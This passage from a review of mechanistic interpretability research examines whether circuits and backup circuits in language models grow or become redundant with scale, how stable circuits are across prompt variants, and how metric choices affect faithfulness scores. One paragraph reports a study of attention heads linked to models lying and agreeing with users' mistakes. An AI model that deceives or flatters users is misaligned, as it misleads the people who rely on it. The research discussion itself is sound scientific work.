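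*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar result for connections. An automatic search kept 4.4% of the connections in Pythia-410M and 2.8% in Pythia-1.4B. These two models have the same number of layers and heads, so the larger model's circuit also had fewer connections in total. The correlation that Tigges and colleagues found between model size and circuit size may therefore be due more to the number of heads than to the number of parameters.

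By one measure, induction circuits hardly grow with model size. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) identifies 3 to 6 induction heads among the 144 in GPT-2 small, 11 of 384 in Pythia-410M, and only 3 each in Pythia-1B and OLMo 1B. But Venkatesh needed 22 ablations to break induction in Pythia-1.4B. Part of the difference may be that the number of heads a model normally uses for a job is not the number that can do it. A model might normally use three heads but have twenty that can do the job, which would make the circuit easy to find but hard to disable.

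Researchers have also searched for whole backup circuits in GPT-2, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B (*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, 2026). They first found the circuit each model uses to tell living things from objects, then deleted that circuit's connections and repeated the search on what was left. In all four models, the best replacement recovered almost nothing. None of them had a compact second circuit, though the search could have missed a backup spread over a very large number of connections.

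Evidence from models of up to about 12 billion parameters does not establish that circuits generally become more diffuse with size. In Pythia, the circuits of larger models use more heads but not a larger share of the model's heads, and the repair of IOI gets weaker. Architecture clearly affects these results, if only because designers choose how many heads a model has, but it remains unproven that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits.

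Researchers know much less about large models. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in four models from 7 to 32 billion parameters, two to five other heads are often enough to reconstruct a head's queries, keys and values. This is a form of redundancy, but the paper does not show that it increases with model size. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters and found that a larger share of heads in the bigger ones are attention sinks, idle heads fixed on the first token. The 405-billion-parameter model has 16,128 heads, nearly 16 times as many as the 8-billion one, but the number active on a given prompt may not have grown in proportion.

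The most direct claim of redundancy at this size comes from *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which studies heads involved both in lying and in agreeing with a user's mistakes. Removing the shared heads affected this behaviour in Mistral-7B. In Llama-3.1 70B, removing 57 such heads, about 1% of the total, had no more effect than removing random heads. The paper concludes that redundant pathways compensate for the loss. Other tests make this plausible by showing that the heads can influence the behaviour. But the estimated effect of removing them was a rise of 3.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17, so a considerable effect in either direction remains possible. The two models also come from different developers, so their results may differ for reasons other than size.

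If removing the known heads has no effect, that is weak evidence for backups unless someone finds the backups. Lieberum and colleagues likewise suspected compensation in Chinchilla 70B but did not confirm it. In both models, researchers could remove the known heads, look for other heads whose contribution rises, and then remove both sets. A collapse in performance only after removing both sets would show a backup in a model of this size.

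## How comparable the circuits are and how representative the tasks

The circuit that researchers find can depend on their prompts and search method as well as on the model. Two models that work in the same way could therefore yield different circuits, and the comparisons so far don't account for this. Researchers have also mostly compared models on tasks that small models can do, which may not be representative of what large models do.

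### One task in different words

A circuit search normally averages over all the prompts for a task and returns one circuit, so it can't reveal whether a model handles some prompts differently from others. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for such differences in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks were IOI, addition, sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of names) and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt might put medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and the model should complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine".

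The experiment began with a deliberate mix of two tasks. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits in Llama-3.1 8B containing the highest-scoring 5% of connections.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The search on mixed prompts merged two mechanisms into one circuit. Of that circuit's connections, 55% appear only in the entity-binding circuit, 15% only in the addition circuit, and 28% in both. The merged circuit still looks like a good account of both tasks, and the merging was not apparent from its faithfulness score.

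The same could happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of the four tasks, changing details such as the number of people, the order of the names or the labels ("Person X" instead of "John"). They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants in the same model. A circuit failed if it performed worse on another variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than sampling noise in the test prompts could explain.

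| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

One of the larger drops in faithfulness occurred in Qwen2.5-7B on lists of eight boxes. The circuit for questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The model's accuracy on such lists was at least 96% at the three positions for which Rai and colleagues report it. The model seems to retrieve early and late items in partly different ways.

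None of the seven pairs of IOI variants in GPT-2 small transferred both ways, although Wang and colleagues found the original circuit in this model. Some of these failures may be only weak evidence about the circuit, because GPT-2 small correctly answered only 61% of the prompts with three people and 68% of those with an extra sentence.

Nainani and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the same model in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They tested the IOI circuit on prompts where its supposed algorithm should fail, such as those that repeat both names. The model reused all the circuit's components and only added connections into them. Rai and colleagues tested connections, so the two results are compatible if the heads stay the same while the connections between them change. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*,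 Franco and colleagues found that circuits for individual IOI prompts fall into families in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. A name-mover head could keep its role across these families while carrying different signals.

Rai and colleagues also measured overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit). For each combination of model, task and type of change, the average overlap was between 0.30 and 0.66. If two circuits are the same size, an overlap of 0.30 means each shares 46% of its connections with the other, and 0.66 means 80%. Two random selections of 5% of a model's connections would overlap by less than 0.03, so the variants have a good deal in common.

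But overlap poorly predicted whether a circuit worked on another variant. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer. In sequence completion, every pair transferred, even though the average overlap in Llama-3.1 8B was only 0.50.

### Different connections, same computation

Judging such overlaps requires knowing how much a circuit changes when researchers repeat the search with fresh prompts of the same kind. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* makes this comparison using a single copying task. The model sees five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and should continue with the target word. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a control set that followed their natural frequencies. The researchers extracted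 75 circuits, using three sets of prompts for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models.

| Pythia model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Share of connections in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 31% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 12% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 4% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 9% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 3% |

Repeating the search with new words from the same band changed the circuit almost as much as moving to another band. In Pythia-1.4B, only about a quarter of the connections appeared in all three searches. Yet on prompts from another set in the same band, the circuits were 99% to 102% as accurate as on their own set. The search seems to pick one of many circuits that would work equally well.

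In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were consistently bigger, and each band's circuit had connections that no other band's did. When the researchers added the connections unique to one band to those shared by all five conditions, accuracy on the other bands rose 81% to 97% as much as on that band. A researcher who had searched only once per band could easily have wrongly concluded that the models have a special mechanism for rare words.

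To check that the test could detect a difference, they also trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and one that required answering from memory. The same procedure detected two mechanisms in the six models where direct ablation had already confirmed them. In a smaller study of subject-verb agreement, as in the copying task, the circuits differed in structure but worked across bands.

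Part of the decline with model size in the table's first column comes from the measure itself, not from larger models being less consistent. If a search kept 31% of the connections at random, two runs would overlap by 0.18 on average, while at 3% they would overlap by less than 0.02. Larger models also have more routes for the same information, so the search has more equivalent circuits to choose from.

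The two 2026 studies disagree less than they seem to. Both tested the copying of a repeated sequence and found that its circuits worked across prompts. Rai and colleagues found failures mostly in IOI and entity binding, where they had changed the prompt's structure and not just its words. In a comparison of two models, a circuit's failure on the other model's prompts is better evidence of a different mechanism than a difference in connections.

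### How the test affects the score

Faithfulness is harder to compare than a single percentage suggests. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher makes when testing a circuit:

- the units, such as heads, layers or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components, the connections between them or complete paths
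- what to put in place of the original activations
- which token positions to change
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two had made the same six methodological choices. Wang and colleagues tested the IOI circuit by replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages at particular positions. The study of Greater-Than in GPT-2 small instead sent corrupted activations along chosen paths at every position. A faithfulness score of 87% would therefore mean different things in the two studies.

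Small changes to a test can alter what it measures. To test whether a circuit is enough to perform a task, a researcher can run the model on a clean prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or run it on a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's components. In the second test, the restored components also send clean information along connections that the circuit doesn't contain, so the score may partly reflect computation outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues found that the scores of the IOI circuit and two others were highly sensitive to choices like these, and concluded that a score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

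They also point out that Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of connections but tested it by whole heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows how much this can matter. The researchers measured the accuracy of a core made up of the connections common to all five conditions. Depending on the model, accuracy was between 12% and 62% when they preserved only those connections, and between 51% and 99% when they preserved every connection leaving the same components. The gap was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, so the looser test inflates accuracy most in larger models.

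The measured effect of a circuit also depends on which values replace the activations in the rest of the model. In Pythia-1.4B, adding one condition's unique connections to the core raised accuracy on that condition by 76 percentage points with corrupted activations, by 14 with average activations, and by 0.4 with zeros. Zero ablation had damaged the model so badly that there was hardly any performance left to compare.

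The circuit found also depends on the search method. ACDC, which produced the 75 circuits, removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a set amount. EAP-IG, which Tigges and colleagues used on Pythia, estimates the effects from gradients. On the copying task, the two methods' circuits overlapped by only 0.28 to 0.60. At the same circuit size, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the four larger models, while ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99%.

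EAP-IG needed 1.5 times as many connections as the ACDC circuit in Pythia-70M, and five times as many in Pythia-1.4B, to recover even half of the model's accuracy. This could make circuits appear to grow with model size when only the search is getting less efficient. Tigges and colleagues studied other tasks and scored them differently, so it is unclear how much this affects their finding that larger models tend to have larger circuits.

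The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues removes some of this variation by fixing the prompts and the score. A version of EAP-IG had the best average score, which shows that the ranking of methods also depends on the task and the measure. The circuit tests use GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and IOI is the only task tested on all four. The benchmark can therefore show which search method works best on a given model, but it offers little basis for comparing small models with large ones.

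### Comparing models with themselves

Before attributing a difference between two models to their size, a researcher should check how much the result varies within each model. Suppose the score is the share of a step's effect that comes from name-mover heads, and the researcher measures it with three wordings of the task (invented numbers):

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
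| Small model | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Large model | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Judged by the first wording alone, name-movers would seem to matter less in the large model, by 0.10. Over all three wordings, the average difference is about 0.04, while scores within each model vary by about 0.15, so these data give no reason to think the models differ. Repeating the search with new prompts of the same wording would show how much of the variation is noise.

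Few comparisons between models include such a check. Most use one set of prompts and one finished model of each size, though Trott used repeated training runs and Tigges and colleagues used training snapshots.

Pooling results from several models creates a related problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares a circuit's relative size with the share of its connections that appear in all five conditions. The correlation was 0.96 across all the models together but averaged 0.01 within individual models. Pythia-70M has relatively large circuits that share many connections, and Pythia-1.4B has relatively small ones that share few. The pooled figure therefore mainly reflects which model each circuit came from, and doesn't show that a larger circuit contains a more universal mechanism.

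The value of 0.01 is not strong evidence that the two quantities are unrelated, because circuit size varies little within a model. In Pythia-410M, it ranges only from about 4% to 5% of the connections. But the pooled correlation effectively compares only five models, however many circuits it includes, and those models also differ in their number of heads and in how well they do the task. The researchers compared 80 pairs of structural and functional measures, and in 47 of them a correlation across the pooled models reversed or disappeared within individual models.

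Repeated searches also help identify the part of a circuit worth comparing. In the models above 70 million parameters, connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit. Previous-token heads were over-represented in the core, as were induction heads in the three largest models, so the familiar copying mechanism was among the most stable parts of the circuit. Connections found in only one condition rarely reappeared when the researchers repeated the search.

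### Which behaviours researchers have compared

The tasks would be unrepresentative even with better measurement. Rai and colleagues set out to study a model only on tasks where it reached about 70% accuracy, which makes sense because a circuit can't explain how a model does a task it can't do. This threshold excluded GPT-2 small from entity binding, where it scored between 11% and 55%, and from addition, where it scored zero. That left only IOI and sequence completion for comparing it with the two mid-size models.

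Researchers also tend to replicate circuits that have already been found, which are probably easier than average to find, perhaps because a few components account for most of the model's performance on the task. Merullo and colleagues chose their second task because it looked similar to IOI, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge testing a narrow range of simple tasks. Circuits could therefore replicate often on these tasks but rarely across everything a large model does.

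Suppose a large model has 1,000 behaviours. The last column gives the share of the model's predictions that depend on each group, and all the numbers are invented.

| Behaviours of the large model | Number | Small-model circuit carries over | Share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already explained in a small model | 10 | 9 | 20% |
| Within a small model's ability, but not explained | 90 | 45 | 60% |
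| Beyond a small model's ability | 900 | 0 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 54 | 100% |

Researchers who tested the ten known circuits would report that 90% carry over, but the rate across all 1,000 behaviours is 5.4%. Both figures are correct, so measuring the ten circuits more accurately would not narrow the gap.

Counting behaviours equally may be unfair to small models, though, because they learn the most common ones. If each circuit within a group accounts for an equal share of that group's predictions, the circuits that carry over account for

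0.9 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 48%

of the large model's predictions. That could be enough for someone who wants to understand how the model handles ordinary text. It would be little comfort to someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour, which is more likely to be in the third group.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and it isn't clear how to count behaviours. Rai and colleagues argue that people's task categories need not match the way a model is organised. For example, most people would call retrieving the contents of the first box and the eighth box the same task, but Qwen2.5-7B may process them as separate tasks. The zero in the third row also covers only complete circuits. A large model could build a new behaviour partly from familiar heads, as Llama-3 70B seems to do when it completes abstract patterns.

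For a fairer sample, researchers could start from the large model, picking passages of ordinary text at random and noting what it predicts well. They could then check whether a small model predicts the same things in the same way. They would also have to report the cases where the search found nothing, which Lindsey and colleagues left out of their account of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### What researchers now aim for

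Some researchers have responded by narrowing their claims about each circuit. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to state more clearly what each circuit is supposed to explain, since the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before looking for circuits. Their method scores every connection on each prompt separately, groups prompts with similar scores and finds one circuit per group. In GPT-2 small, it separated IOI prompts from sequence completion prompts without task labels, and IOI prompts with three people from those with two.

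They treat these groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, to be tested by checking where each circuit works. That caution is justified because random groups also did well on a score that counts only the best circuit for each prompt, although their circuits did not specialise in any type of prompt. The method also has no settled way yet to assign a new prompt to a group.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models fully. It now prefers to start from a concrete safety problem and measure whether partial understanding helps to solve it. Under this approach, a circuit from a small model only has to suggest something useful to try on a large one, and its value is judged by testing that idea on the large model.

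In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI argues that researchers should still pursue the older goal of fully understanding how networks work, and that progress on small models is a reasonable way to get there. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained models in which most weights are zero, so that each component has few connections and the circuits are much smaller and easier to check. These models are small, and the researchers report that making them much larger while keeping them interpretable remains difficult. A complete circuit in such a model would also differ from one in an ordinary large model because both the size and the training method are different.
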